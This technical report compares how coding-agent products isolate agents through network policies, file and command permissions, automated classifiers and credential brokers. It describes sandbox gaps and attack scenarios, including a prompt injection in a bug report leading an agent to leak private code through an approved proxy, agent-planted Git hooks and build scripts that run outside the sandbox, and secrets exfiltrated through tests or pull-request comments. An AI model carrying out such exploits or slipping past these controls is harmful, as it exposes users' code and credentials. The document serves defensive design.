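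A local sandbox can also accept inbound connections. Docker offers a mode in which the agent works on a private copy of the repository, and the user fetches the changes with Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code. Before version 0.54.0, released on 16 November 2026, the user fetched them through a port on their computer that required no login. That version replaced the port with a connection that only the user's own account can open (Docker release notes, 2026). Customers can turn the old method back on, but this exposes the repository and its history to other accounts on that computer.

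### How Docker's local default changed

In January 2026, Docker (2026) launched a microVM version of its local sandboxes with allow and deny lists for network access. Its documentation of 10 March gave the default policy as "allow", except for internal addresses. An unofficial copy of Docker's *Policies* from 3 April instead describes a default that blocks all outbound web traffic unless a rule permits it. Docker's own page of 11 May gives the same default.

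Docker introduced the new default with a new product. The March page covers `docker sandbox`, a command in Docker Desktop, while the later pages cover a separate program called `sbx`. Ecosyste.ms' *Docker Sandboxes* dates the repository for `sbx` releases to 3 March 2026. The older product's saved default policy survived upgrades, so updating it would not have tightened access for existing users.

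At first, `sbx` asked the user to choose among the presets Open, Balanced and Locked Down. A June 2026 pre-release preselected Balanced, according to NewReleases' *github docker/sbx-releases v0.32.0-rc1*, and Docker's *Local policy* shows the same prompt in August. A user who presses Enter without choosing now gets an allowlist instead of the open internet, but still sees the other two options.

Docker's Locked Down setting blocks traffic even to the company that runs the agent's model, so an agent may not work until the user adds a rule for it. In August, Docker fixed this for Claude by allowing Claude sandboxes to reach the Anthropic services they need. The Balanced setting is more convenient but broad. It allows traffic to package managers, code hosts and common cloud services, and since version 0.35.0, to all of Microsoft's Azure file storage. Docker acknowledges that the default list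 contains wildcards such as `*.googleapis.com`, which cover much more than AI services, and advises users to remove entries they do not need.

Docker chose a different default for its cloud service, released on 26 August (Docker, 2026). The service applies the Open preset by default to every sandbox started from its launcher, according to Docker's *Network policies* (November 2026). Adding the Balanced preset does not narrow access, because Open already allows every destination. When a developer moves a project from a laptop to the cloud launcher, the sandbox can therefore go from reaching a list of development sites to reaching the whole internet, unless someone has first changed the account's settings.

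## Which files can an agent change and which commands can it run without asking?

When an agent runs on a dedicated machine, its vendor usually lets it change any file and run any command. On a user's own computer, agents can typically change only files in the project folder without asking. Vendors differ more on shell commands there. Some run them in a sandbox, some ask the user first, and Claude Code now sends most of them to an automated reviewer.

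### Full control of a disposable machine

In Docker's local sandboxes, the agent runs as an ordinary user but can use `sudo` to run commands with administrator rights. According to Docker, as of November 2026 the agent can install packages and change any file in its microVM. It also gets a private Docker Engine, the program that builds and runs containers. Sharing the user's engine would be dangerous because, as Anthropic warns, access to it effectively gives access to the whole computer.

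Claude Code on the web starts each session in a fresh virtual machine with Docker and two database programs already installed. As of July 2026, Anthropic runs the customer's setup script as root, the administrator account. Customers get no command line, so Claude runs every command for them. Claude can edit files in these sessions without asking, whichever permission mode the customer picks, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* (September 2026).

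Cursor's cloud agents run every terminal command without asking so that they can keep testing and correcting their work. By default, its agent on the user's own computer needs approval to run commands. The difference makes sense because a mistaken command in the cloud damages a machine that Cursor can replace.

An agent that fixes tests usually doesn't need administrator rights, but they do little harm on a machine that holds only one repository. The network, credentials and shared folders that the vendor connects to the machine matter more. Administrator rights may let an agent disable protections that run inside the machine, so vendors should enforce important limits from outside it. Docker does this for network traffic by routing it through a proxy on the user's computer.

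### What survives a session

A disposable machine protects later work only if the vendor or the user disposes of it. For Claude Code on the web, Anthropic takes a snapshot of the disk after the setup script finishes and starts new sessions from it for about seven days. It rebuilds the snapshot sooner if the customer changes the script or the allowed network hosts.

Packages that Claude installs during a session do not carry over to other sessions, so a misled agent can't leave a malicious program on disk for the next new session. But if the setup script installed the malicious program, every session will start with it until Anthropic rebuilds the snapshot. If the script installs it again, later sessions will start with it too.

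Cursor keeps encrypted snapshots of its agents' disks so that agents can start or resume without repeating the setup. As of September 2026, it deletes a snapshot after 90 days without use. Customers can delete an agent's conversation history but not its snapshots. If an agent writes a password to disk, the customer should change the password rather than wait for the snapshot to expire.

In Docker's local sandboxes, installed packages and changed settings remain through stops and restarts until the user removes the sandbox. Some files remain even after removal, including those in a shared project folder and in the skills store, a collection of instructions and scripts that several sandboxes can use. An agent with write access to the store can change what agents in other sandboxes later load.

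The main text of Docker's documentation describes this store as read-only by default, but a diagram on the isolation page shows it as writable unless the user opts out. Users who don't need shared skills can create a sandbox without the store.

### How local agents compare

| Local agent | Reads without asking | Writes without asking | Shell commands | Operating-system sandbox | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
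| Codex | Files, with no outer limit stated | Project and temporary folders, except protected paths | Run freely inside the sandbox, without network access | On | June 2026 |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Project files, and others after a first question | Project files, except protected paths | A second model reviews most of them | Off | November 2026 |
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Project files | None | Ask, unless read-only | Off | November 2026 |
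| Cursor | Files, with no outer limit stated | Project files, except configuration files | Ask | Default not stated | September 2026 |
| Copilot CLI, manual mode | Project and temporary folders | None | Ask, unless recognized as read-only | Off | November 2026 |
| Zed | Most of the disk | Project and temporary files, except Git's own data | Ask for access beyond the sandbox | On, by implication | August 2026 |

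Codex and the code editor Zed rely most on a sandbox. OpenAI recommends Codex's default mode for folders under version control, where a user can undo bad edits, and read-only access for other folders. Codex may start in read-only mode until the user confirms that they trust the folder.

Codex counts temporary folders such as `/tmp` as part of its workspace, though other programs may keep files there too. On Linux, Zed instead gives commands an empty temporary folder and clears it between commands, according to Zed's *Sandboxing* (August 2026). Zed's approach is closer to least privilege, but a program that expects to find its earlier temporary files may fail.

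By default, Cursor's local agent can edit most project files immediately but needs approval to run terminal commands, according to Cursor's *Agent Security* (September 2026). But Cursor warns that if a project uses auto-reload, which restarts a program whenever its code changes, the agent's changes may run before the user has reviewed them.

In manual mode, Copilot CLI, GitHub's local agent, asks before editing files or running commands, but an approval can cover more than the user expects. According to Dev Leader's *The GitHub Copilot CLI Permission Model*, a guide to the version current on 18 November 2026, any rule that lets the agent open pull requests (proposed changes to a project) with GitHub's command-line tool also lets it merge and close them.

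In a white paper on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, the security firm NCC Group found that some coding agents run without a sandbox by default and that sandboxes differ between operating systems. It also warned that sandbox modes and permissions interact in ways that make it harder to understand what an agent should be able to do.

### How Claude Code decides what to run

According to Anthropic, Claude Code was read-only by default in October 2025. It now starts in auto mode in interactive terminal sessions and in the VS Code editor. Anthropic extended this default to every plan with version 2.1.283, but Claude Code still starts in Manual mode for organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy rules. Runs without a person present also start in Manual mode, and Claude Code then refuses any action that would need approval unless the customer has arranged another way to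 approve it.

In auto mode, Claude Code handles an action in this order:

1. It applies the user's own rules for allowing, asking about or denying actions, with a few exceptions.
2. It approves read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder.
3. It sends almost everything else to a classifier, the model behind its automated review.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives a reason and can try another approach.

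In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Auto mode also suspends rules that would let Claude run any code, such as unrestricted permission to use the Python interpreter, because those rules would let commands skip the classifier.

For the test-fixing agent, step 2 covers reading and editing the code. A command that runs the tests normally goes to the classifier. By default, the classifier allows Claude to install packages that the project already lists as dependencies. It blocks commands that download and immediately run a program, as well as edits that disable a test guarding a security feature.

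The classifier also allows pushes to any ordinary branch, including the main one, if the content passes its other checks. That is more access than the task needs, and more than GitHub's hosted agent gets. The repository owner can still protect the main branch on the server, and that protection applies to Claude Code.

Claude Code has a separate check for `rm` and `rmdir` commands that would delete a "critical path", such as the user's home folder or the whole project. In September 2026, the classifier decided whether these commands could run in auto mode. By November, Claude Code asked the user instead and refused the command if the user didn't answer within two minutes.

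Anthropic warns that this check can miss some commands and does not replace a sandbox. It also covers only those two commands, so another program that Claude Code has approved could delete the same files. The sandbox does not stop a command from deleting the project folder, because the agent needs write access there. A recent copy of the project stored elsewhere protects better against that mistake.

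### Why agents can read so much

The table shows tighter limits on writing than on reading. Commands in Zed's sandbox can read most of the disk. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read everything except certain denied folders, and Anthropic acknowledges that the readable files include some that contain credentials.

Broad read access helps ordinary tools work because a test, for example, may need a compiler, system libraries and settings stored outside the project. When users restrict reading on macOS, Codex can add selected system permissions so that common tools keep running.

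Codex and Zed offset broad read access by blocking commands from accessing the network by default. But the text of any file the agent reads still goes to the company that runs the model. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* (November 2026) points out that isolation does not change this.

Claude Code's auto mode asks the user the first time one of its file tools tries to read outside the project. The user can allow or refuse that one read, or make either answer permanent. Permanent approval lets the file tools read elsewhere on the disk without asking. In background sessions, Claude Code allows these reads without asking.

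Copilot CLI's limit on reading is narrower but less reliable. Copilot CLI checks the paths it finds in a command, and Dev Leader notes that it can miss a path inside a complex command or a custom variable. A sandbox would apply the limit when the program tried to open the file, however the command was written.

### What Claude Code's sandbox does not cover

Claude can reach files through built-in tools, such as Read and Edit, which run inside the Claude Code program, or through shell commands, which start separate programs. The sandbox restricts only those separate programs.

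University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* (August 2026) says the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. If a user blocks a folder only in the sandbox's settings, shell commands cannot read it but the Read tool still can. When the sandbox is on, a permission rule that denies reading is safer because Claude Code applies it to both sandboxed commands and the Read tool.

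Local MCP servers run outside the shell sandbox with the user's full access. So do Claude Code's hooks, which are commands it runs automatically at set points in a session. To restrict these too, a user has to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime. Anthropic says the shell sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended work.

Other local agents have similar gaps. Copilot CLI's file tools run outside its sandbox and check the sandbox rules themselves. Zed's sandbox covers its terminal and web-fetching tools but not its language servers, the programs that analyse code while the user edits it.

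### When the sandbox does not start

Even when a user has turned on Claude Code's sandbox, Claude Code runs commands outside it by default if a required program is missing or the operating system is unsupported. In May 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Code showed a warning first. The October documentation describes the same fallback but doesn't mention a warning.

On Windows, Claude Code has no shell sandbox unless the user runs it inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment. On Linux, the sandbox needs extra software, and Ubuntu 24.04 and later block part of it until the user adds an exception. When commands run without the sandbox, permission rules and the current permission mode still apply, so the classifier and approval prompts remain in place.

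The fallback lets people keep working on unsupported machines, but it goes against the principle of fail-safe defaults. Users who want Claude Code to exit instead can set `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true`. Anthropic's sandbox runtime is stricter. It will not start if its settings file is invalid, and it blocks the network and nearly all writes if the file is missing.

Zed and Copilot CLI can also run without their sandboxes. If Zed's sandbox cannot start on Linux, Zed may run the command anyway and include a warning in the command's output. On an unsupported computer, Copilot CLI can start with the sandbox off and show a warning, even if the user's saved settings turn it on.

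Commands can also run outside Claude Code's sandbox even when the sandbox is working properly. If the sandbox causes a command to fail, Claude may ask to rerun it outside. The user decides in Manual mode, and the classifier decides in auto mode. If the user has already written a rule allowing that command, the rule also covers the unsandboxed retry, so no further approval is needed. Users can turn off these retries with strict sandbox mode.

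### Files that run later

An agent can cause harm outside its sandbox by changing a file that another program later runs. Git hooks, for example, are scripts in a project's `.git` folder that Git runs automatically at certain moments, such as before it records a change. If an agent adds a hook and the user later runs Git in an ordinary terminal, the hook runs with the user's full access.

Vendors protect some paths inside folders that the agent can otherwise change. Codex makes `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` read-only. Zed protects Git's data even if the user approves writing everywhere else. These rules also stop the agent from committing its work (recording it in the project's history) inside the sandbox, because Git has to write to `.git`.

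Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to a smaller part of `.git` (the hooks and the main settings file), so the agent can still commit. It also blocks changes to shell startup files, some editor settings and the files from which Claude Code loads its own permissions and tools. Without that last protection, an agent could add a command that would run outside the sandbox the next time Claude Code started. To exempt one protected path, users must turn off all of the sandbox's file restrictions.

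Claude Code has a separate list of protected paths for its built-in editing tools. The list includes the whole `.git` folder and the settings files of several package managers. In auto mode, writes to these paths go to the classifier even if a user's rule allows them.

No vendor can protect every file that might run, because the agent's job is often to edit such files, as when it fixes a test by changing code that the developer will then run. In an example from Zed, an agent edits a Makefile (a list of build commands) inside the sandbox, and the user later runs it outside the sandbox. Some language servers run code from the project automatically, so opening the project in an editor may be enough to run code the agent changed.

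A change can also run on a company's servers, because many teams use automated systems that test or publish code after someone pushes it. Claude Code's classifier blocks any change to these systems' settings that would send secrets somewhere new. It checks for this on every branch, even if the push wouldn't start the system.

In Docker's local sandboxes, the agent can work in the user's own folder (a direct mount) or on a private copy (clone mode).

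| | Direct mount | Clone mode |
|---|---|---|
| Files the agent edits | The user's own files | A private copy inside the microVM |
| Access to the original repository | Read and write | Read only |
| When changes reach the user's files | Immediately | After the user fetches and applies them |
| New Git hooks | Appear in the user's repository | Stay in the private copy |
| Changed build scripts | Can run on the user's computer immediately | Can run there after the user applies the changes |

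The usual command for starting a sandbox, `sbx run`, mounts the current folder directly. Edits appear in the user's editor at once, but the agent also gets access to hidden files, build scripts and Git hooks. Docker advises users to review changes before running any modified code. They have to check the hooks separately because `git diff` does not show changes to them.

Clone mode suits the test-fixing agent better because the agent needs to propose a change rather than edit the user's files. The user takes an extra step to fetch the work and can review it before applying it. But if the user misses a harmful change to a test file, applies it, and then runs the tests, the harmful code will still run on their computer.

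## Which credentials does an agent get, and can it read them?

To push a branch, the test-fixing agent needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves to another service that the agent may act there. If a customer adds other secrets for the task, such as a database password, most hosted agents let the programs they run read those secrets. Some vendors protect the GitHub login better. Anthropic and Docker, for example, keep it outside the agent's machine unless the customer puts a copy inside.

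Most services accept a token from whoever presents it. Tuttle points out that malicious code can copy such a token to another server, where someone can keep using it long after the sandbox has stopped. The customer then has to revoke the token, because deleting the sandbox doesn't disable it.

### What happens to the secrets a customer adds

| Product | Where the secret goes | Can the agent's programs read it? | As of |
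|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | To the setup script only | No | June 2026 |
| Cursor, Build Secret | To the image build only | No | September 2026 |
| Cursor, Runtime Secret | Into the environment, but hidden from the transcript | Yes | September 2026 |
| Cursor, Environment Variable | Into the environment, in plain view | Yes | September 2026 |
| Devin, in a customer's own cloud | Into the environment, but hidden on the user's screen | Yes | July 2026 |
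| Copilot cloud agent | Into the environment, but masked in session logs | Yes | Undated |
| Claude Code on the web | Into the environment, in plain view | Yes | July 2026 |
| Docker, local | Nowhere inside the sandbox, with some exceptions | No | October 2026 |
| Vercel Sandbox, with an injection rule | Nowhere inside the sandbox | No | August 2026 |
| Deno Sandbox | Nowhere inside the sandbox | No | January 2026 |

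"The environment" here means environment variables, named values that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to every program it starts. If a session has a database password in an environment variable, the test runner, the test files and any package the tests load can all read it.

Cursor removes the contents of Runtime Secrets from the agent's tool results, chat transcript, commits and commit messages. This keeps the model from seeing a secret's value or committing it by accident. But programs the agent runs still receive the real value, and they can send it over the network without printing it because Cursor's agents have open internet access by default. People who open the agent's terminal can also read the value.

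Cognition's *VPC Deployment Overview* describes a similar arrangement for customers who host Devin's machines in their own cloud network. Cognition decrypts the secrets when a session starts, loads them as environment variables and encrypts them again. The document mentions redacting the secrets only in output shown to the user, so the model may be able to read them.

Codex cloud's two phases avoid this problem, because OpenAI removes the secrets before the model takes control. This works for a token that downloads private packages, which the task needs only during setup, but not for a test that logs in to a payment company's trial server, because the password is gone by the time the agent runs the test. A setup script may also accidentally leave the agent a copy of the token by writing it into a package manager's settings file, since Codex saves the disk after setup and OpenAI describes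 removing only the secrets it stores.

Cursor's Build Secrets serve roughly the same purpose for customers who build their own machine image. Cursor tells them to attach each secret to a single build step.

In July 2026, Anthropic said that the cloud environments in Claude Code on the web had no dedicated secrets store. It told customers not to put credentials in environment variables, which any command Claude runs can read. Anyone who uses the environment can also read them, and if an administrator shares an environment, every member's sessions receive its values. By November, customers could store a key for a particular service, so the July advice may no longer cover every option.

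A Copilot session starts with none of the customer's secrets. GitHub withholds Actions secrets, which belong to its automation system, and has a separate category called Agents secrets. Copilot can use Agents secrets during both setup and the task, so a test can log in to a service, but this also exposes the secrets to whatever the agent reads and runs. GitHub says they are typically used for access to a private package registry and for MCP server keys.

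Since May 2026, an organization has been able to share one Agents secret with any or all of its repositories, according to GitHub's *More flexible secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). This saves administrators from copying settings, but also makes it easy to give every project's agent a secret that only one project needs. Doppler's *GitHub Copilot Agents*, a guide from a secrets-management company, notes that the "All Repositories" option includes public repositories.

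### Secrets that arrive by other routes

An agent can get credentials that nobody added to a settings page. If a developer once committed a password to the repository, every agent that clones the repository gets that password.

Claude Code can also upload a local repository to a cloud session when GitHub isn't available. As of Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, on macOS and Linux it leaves out uncommitted changes to files whose names suggest credentials, such as `.env`. The session still gets any committed version of those files. On Windows (outside WSL), Claude Code uploads uncommitted changes to tracked files whatever their names. The upload normally includes the history of every branch, so it may contain passwords that someone has since deleted.

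The agent program also needs a credential for its own model. OpenAI warns that if a user runs local Codex with full access inside a development container, a malicious project can steal anything in that container, including Codex's own login.

OpenAI's service for companies that build their own agents uses a key that would be of little use to a thief, which is the next best protection when a program has to hold a secret. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* (September 2026) says that code from the agent can read the key in its environment. But that key can only connect an environment to OpenAI's service, and OpenAI tells customers to keep their more powerful application key elsewhere.

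### Which repositories and branches can the agent reach?

Hosted agents usually connect to GitHub through a GitHub App, an identity that an organization installs on its account with a list of permissions and repositories. The person who installs the app therefore sets much of the agent's access before anyone gives the agent a task.

| Agent | Repositories | Where it can push | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
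| Copilot cloud agent | The one it is working on | One branch | July 2026 |
| Claude Code on the web | Those attached to the session, for API requests | The session's current branch | July 2026 |
| Devin | All or selected ones, as the installer chooses | Any branch that GitHub's rules leave open | November 2026 |
| Cursor cloud agents | Those the customer opens to its app | No branch limit stated | September 2026 |
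| Vibe | All or selected ones, as the installer chooses | No branch limit stated | Undated |

Copilot's default is the closest to what the test-fixing task needs. According to GitHub's *Application card*, the agent can push only to the branch of an existing pull request or to a new branch whose name begins with `copilot/`, and it responds only to people with write access to the repository. These limits apply regardless of the model's output, so a prompt injection cannot make Copilot push to the main branch.

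Claude Code on the web limits pushes in a similar way, so it is stricter on pushes than the local version, whose auto mode can approve pushes to other branches.

For Devin and Vibe, the choice between all repositories and selected ones matters most. Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions* recommends the narrowest access that fits the work, and says "All repositories" is for customers who want new repositories to become available automatically. An administrator who picks it also grants access to future repositories, including any that turn out to be sensitive.

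Cognition's *Devin GitHub integration* lists 23 permissions that Devin requires. Devin can create repositories and can read and write code, pull requests, issues and workflows (the instructions for automated jobs). It can also read an organization's member list and its secret-scanning alerts, which flag credentials that someone has committed to the code. Cognition gives a reason for each permission; for example, Devin reads the alerts so that it can help fix them. The reasons are sensible for a product that does many jobs, but the app holds all 23 permissions during every task, even when the agent is fixing one failing test and needs only a few. Cognition recommends protection rules on the main branch so that Devin cannot merge a change before the required checks pass.

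Devin's machine can also hold a token for `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool. The token lets Devin call GitHub's API directly, while ordinary Git operations go through Cognition's proxy. Devin's *Security Profiles* (August 2026) explains that Devin can still push code and open pull requests if an administrator removes the token. A profile can also limit Devin to reading repositories. Both restrictions are off by default. Removing the token has little effect on test fixing, because the Git integration covers the whole task.

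### When permission to push is also permission to run code

A push can start automated workflows, which may have access to secrets that the agent doesn't. By default, GitHub requires a person with write access to approve workflows that Copilot's pull requests trigger.

Anthropic sets a different limit in Claude Tag, a beta product that lets a team give Claude work from a chat channel. Anthropic's *Configure GitHub access* (July 2026) says Claude cannot directly start a workflow or approve a waiting one, because that would run new code with the repository's Actions secrets. But Claude can edit workflow files, and when it pushes a branch, the push triggers the same workflows as anyone else's. Depending on how a team has written its workflows, the push could run code with those same secrets. Teams that rely on the restriction should check which workflows run on a push and what those workflows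 can read.

Claude Tag restricts access to repositories more tightly. An owner grants repositories to an access bundle, and a channel under one bundle cannot reach repositories that belong only to another. For example, an owner can give a support team's channel a bundle that doesn't include the payments code.

### One request to GitHub through a credential broker

A credential broker is a proxy outside the sandbox that adds a secret to approved requests, so that the agent can use the secret without seeing it. Suppose an agent in Docker's local sandbox has pushed its fix and now opens a pull request with `gh`. Docker's *Architecture* (November 2026) and Docker's *Manage credentials* (August 2026) describe what happens:

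1. The agent runs the `gh` command. Where `gh` expects a GitHub token, it finds a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`, and it puts this in the request's authorization header.
2. The request leaves the microVM and reaches a proxy on the user's computer.
3. The proxy checks whether the network policy allows `api.github.com`. If it doesn't, the request goes no further.
4. The proxy looks up the real token, which the user has stored in the computer's keychain.
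5. The proxy overwrites the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.
6. GitHub accepts the token and opens the pull request. Its response travels back through the proxy to the agent.

The agent holds only a placeholder for the GitHub token. Docker's proxy adds the real token only to requests for six GitHub domains, so if a prompt injection makes the agent send its token to an attacker's server, the attacker receives only the placeholder.

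The proxy has to decrypt the request to change its header. Vercel's firewall does this by creating a certificate authority for each sandbox, which lets the firewall stand in for the destination. According to Tuttle, Vercel discards the authority when the sandbox stops.

### How the brokers differ

| Broker | What the sandbox holds | What limits the real token | Who sets it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's GitHub proxy | A limited credential or a placeholder | Attached repositories, current branch | Anthropic |
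| Docker | A placeholder | A list of domains per service | The user stores the secret |
| Deno | A placeholder | A list of hosts per secret | The customer, in code |
| Vercel | No credential | Domain, path, method, query and headers | The customer, in code |
| Cloudflare | No credential | Whatever the customer programs | The customer, in code |

Anthropic's proxy checks the most by default. Git inside the virtual machine uses a limited credential, which the proxy verifies and exchanges for the user's real GitHub token. That token may give access to every repository the user can access, so keeping the agent's access narrow depends on the proxy's limits on branches and repositories.

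Docker's proxy controls where the token goes, but any finer limits come from the token's own permissions. Docker suggests storing the user's existing `gh` login as the GitHub secret, which is convenient but lets the agent do whatever that login permits. Service secrets are also global by default, so every new sandbox can use them. A user can restrict a secret to one sandbox and can store a GitHub token with narrower permissions.

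Deno asks customers to name the approved hosts when they add a secret. Vercel also lets them limit a token to requests with a certain path and method, so a program could submit results to an API without being able to read anything from it. In an example from Vercel, the firewall adds a GitHub token while trusted code clones the repositories, then stops adding it before untrusted code runs. Cloudflare (2026) has the customer write a small program that handles outgoing requests and holds the secrets outside the sandbox.

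In these three products, the customer has to set up the broker, and a developer can still pass a token as an environment variable. Setting up a broker also doesn't restrict network access. *Full Sandbox egress firewall now available on Hobby plan* (Tuttle, 2026) gives a sample policy that hides a token from the code but allows every domain, so the code could still send the repository anywhere.

### When the real secret gets inside anyway

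Placeholders break some programs. In Claude Code on the web, a script that reads the GitHub token variable directly gets the text `proxy-injected`, which it cannot use as a token. The easiest fix is for the customer to set a real token, but Anthropic then passes that token into the virtual machine unchanged, where every program can read it.

Docker has an experimental feature for programs that require a token in a certain format or send it somewhere other than the header. The user chooses the placeholder's format, and the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token wherever it appears in a request to the chosen hosts.

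Signing in can also put a secret inside the sandbox. For several built-in agents, the user signs in on their own computer and the login stays there. Docker doesn't support this for agents that other companies package for its sandboxes, and if the user signs in inside one of those sandboxes, the real token is stored there. A package can also have Docker pass the real token into the sandbox. Docker's *Security model* (October 2026) states that credential values never enter the virtual machine. That is true of credentials that the proxy manages, but not in these cases.

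Many developers log in to Git servers with SSH keys, which Docker lets the sandbox use without copying them. If the user is running an SSH agent (a program that holds the keys), Docker connects the sandbox to it. Programs in the sandbox can request signatures but cannot read the keys. A misled coding agent could still request signatures for as long as the sandbox runs.

### Capabilities and the confused deputy

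The brokers described so far mostly protect broad tokens with separate rules. Another approach is to make the token narrow. The idea goes back to *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1966), which proposed giving each running program a list of capabilities. Each capability pointed to a particular object, such as a block of memory, and specified what the program could do with it. The operating system kept the list, so a program could not forge an entry. A program could start a subordinate program and pass on only some of its capabilities.

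For a coding agent, a capability would be a token that lets the agent push to one branch, rather than proof that the agent is working for a certain developer.

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) shows why the difference matters. It describes a compiler on a shared commercial computer that had permission to write in a system directory, which held both the compiler's usage statistics and the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

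The compiler was a deputy acting for two parties, and it had no way to specify whose authority to use for each file. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. The user would not have had a capability for the billing records, so could not have directed the compiler to write to them.

Cognition states that Devin's GitHub connection uses the permissions granted to the organization, not those of the person running the session. A developer who can only read a repository might therefore get Devin to change it, if Devin's GitHub app can write there and the developer can start a session with that repository. Cognition prevents this in one case, by requiring anyone who starts Devin from a pull request comment to have write access to the repository.

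Prompt injection turns any agent with broad access into a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority for someone else. For example, a stranger with no right to read a company's private code can file a bug report that instructs an agent with access to fetch it. Capabilities help by limiting what the agent can reach, but it can still be tricked into misusing the ones it needs for its task.

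### Narrowing an organization-wide token

Dennis and Van Horn's capabilities worked only within one computer. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2014) introduced a token that works between computers. A macaroon carries a list of conditions, called caveats, and a signature that covers all of them. Any holder can add a caveat to narrow what the token permits, without contacting the service that issued it, but cannot remove existing caveats.

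The method uses a keyed hash, HMAC, which turns a key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can repeat the calculation, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. Suppose that a code host accepts macaroons and gives a company called Acme a token for all of its repositories. *K* is a key that only the code host knows. Before the test-fixing agent starts, the program that launches it adds three caveats:

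```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "write access to all Acme repositories")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "only the repository acme/shop")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "only the branch fix-failing-test")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "only before 15:00 today")
```

Each result becomes the key for the next line. The launcher started with *s0*, so it could calculate the rest. It gives the agent the four texts and *s3*, but keeps *s0* secret.

When the agent pushes, the code host starts from *K*, repeats the four calculations and compares the result with *s3*. If they match, it checks that the request meets every condition. A push to `fix-failing-test` at 14:30 succeeds, but a push to the main branch fails, as does any push after 15:00.

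If the agent deletes the time limit from the list, it also needs *s2*, the signature that matches the shorter list. It has only *s3* and cannot calculate *s2* from it. The agent can add a caveat that allows pushes to the main branch, but it still can't push there, because every caveat must hold at once and another one restricts pushes to `fix-failing-test`. Adding a caveat could be useful before the agent hands the token to a helper agent, to limit the helper to reading.

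| Access | What someone who stole the token could change | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Original token | Every Acme repository | Until Acme cancels it |
| With the repository caveat | Any branch of the shop's code | Until Acme cancels it |
| With the branch caveat too | One branch that a person will review | Until Acme cancels it |
| With all three | One branch that a person will review | Until 15:00 |

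Anyone who holds a macaroon can still use it, so a thief could use the last version until 15:00. The one-hour limit also means that an agent working all afternoon needs a new token each hour from something outside the sandbox. The scheme works only if the service that receives the token can check the caveats. If a code host accepts only ordinary tokens, a proxy can check the repository and branch instead, as Anthropic's does, but the customer then has to trust the proxy with the broad token.

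Vendors have been quicker to adopt the goal of limiting an agent's authority to the task at hand than the technique for doing so. OpenAI's guidance on agent security for large companies lists this goal as one of its principles.

### Short-lived identity tokens

Cursor recommends another alternative to stored keys, based on OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for proving identity to another service. A Cursor agent gets a token signed by Cursor from a service on its own machine, then presents it to a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google. The provider checks the signature and decides what access to give. The customer therefore doesn't have to store a long-lived cloud key with Cursor, where it could be stolen.

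An identity token identifies its holder to a service, which then looks up what that holder may do, whereas a macaroon itself lists what its holder may do. If an administrator has linked Cursor's agents to a powerful cloud role, an identity token that expires in minutes still grants all of that role's permissions. A misled agent can also request another token while its session lasts.

OIDC helps most when a customer connects it to narrow permissions. Vercel can forward a sandbox's requests to a proxy the customer runs, along with an OIDC token that identifies the team, project and sandbox. Tuttle suggests that the proxy could exchange this identity for a narrowly scoped credential. For the test-fixing sandbox, the proxy would verify the sandbox's identity, look up its task and use a credential that works only for that repository.

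### What a misled agent can still do

A broker stops attackers from stealing the secret, but the agent can still use it. In *Security boundaries in agentic architectures*, Ubl and Arora (2026) concede that with the kind of proxy Vercel sells, generated code can make unexpected API calls while the system is running, and the proxy will add the credentials to them.

An agent in Docker's sandbox can leak private code without ever seeing the developer's GitHub token. Suppose the sandbox's proxy holds the developer's everyday GitHub login, and someone hides an instruction in a bug report to copy private code into a public repository. An agent that follows the instruction sends an ordinary request to `api.github.com`, an approved domain, and the proxy adds the login as it would for any other request. If the login has permission to write to that repository, GitHub accepts the upload and the code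 becomes public, even though the proxy worked as designed.

Narrower rules would block that request. Anthropic's proxy would reject it if the user hadn't attached the public repository to the session, and a caveat naming one private repository would also block it. Ubl and Arora similarly recommend giving a support agent a tool that works only on one customer's data, rather than one that accepts any customer's number, because an injection could change the number. For the test-fixing agent, that means a push command with a preset repository and branch.

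They also recommend running the agent program and the code it generates on separate machines. When both share a sandbox, generated code can steal the agent program's own credentials or misuse them through the broker. For example, a malicious test file on a separate machine can't reach the key used to pay for the model, but the broker can still supply whatever credential the test needs.

Even the narrowest useful permission leaves some room for harm. An agent that can push to one branch can push bad code to it. Anthropic's proxy also lets pull-request operations work normally. In a public repository, anyone can read a pull request's title, description and comments, so an agent could use them to publish the contents of a private file in its working folder without pushing to a forbidden branch or revealing a token.

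## How do operating-system sandboxes, containers and microVMs isolate an agent?

Limits on files, networks and credentials work only if programs cannot get around them. To stop programs from doing so, vendors of coding agents mostly rely on operating-system sandboxes, containers, gVisor and microVMs. These designs differ mainly in how much of the host (the computer underneath) an untrusted program can attack.

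### Kernels and system calls

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware. Ordinary programs cannot use the disk, the network or another program's memory directly, so they must send the kernel a request, called a system call. Linux has several hundred system calls, for jobs such as opening a file or starting a program.

Suppose a developer named Ana runs a coding agent on her Linux laptop, and the agent starts a test that tries to open `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519`, her private key for logging in to servers. With no sandbox, this happens:

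1. The test makes a system call that contains the file's path.
2. The processor pauses the test and runs the kernel, which has full control of the machine.
3. The kernel follows the path, folder by folder, to the file.
4. The kernel checks whether the test's user account may read the file. The agent runs under Ana's account, so the answer is yes.
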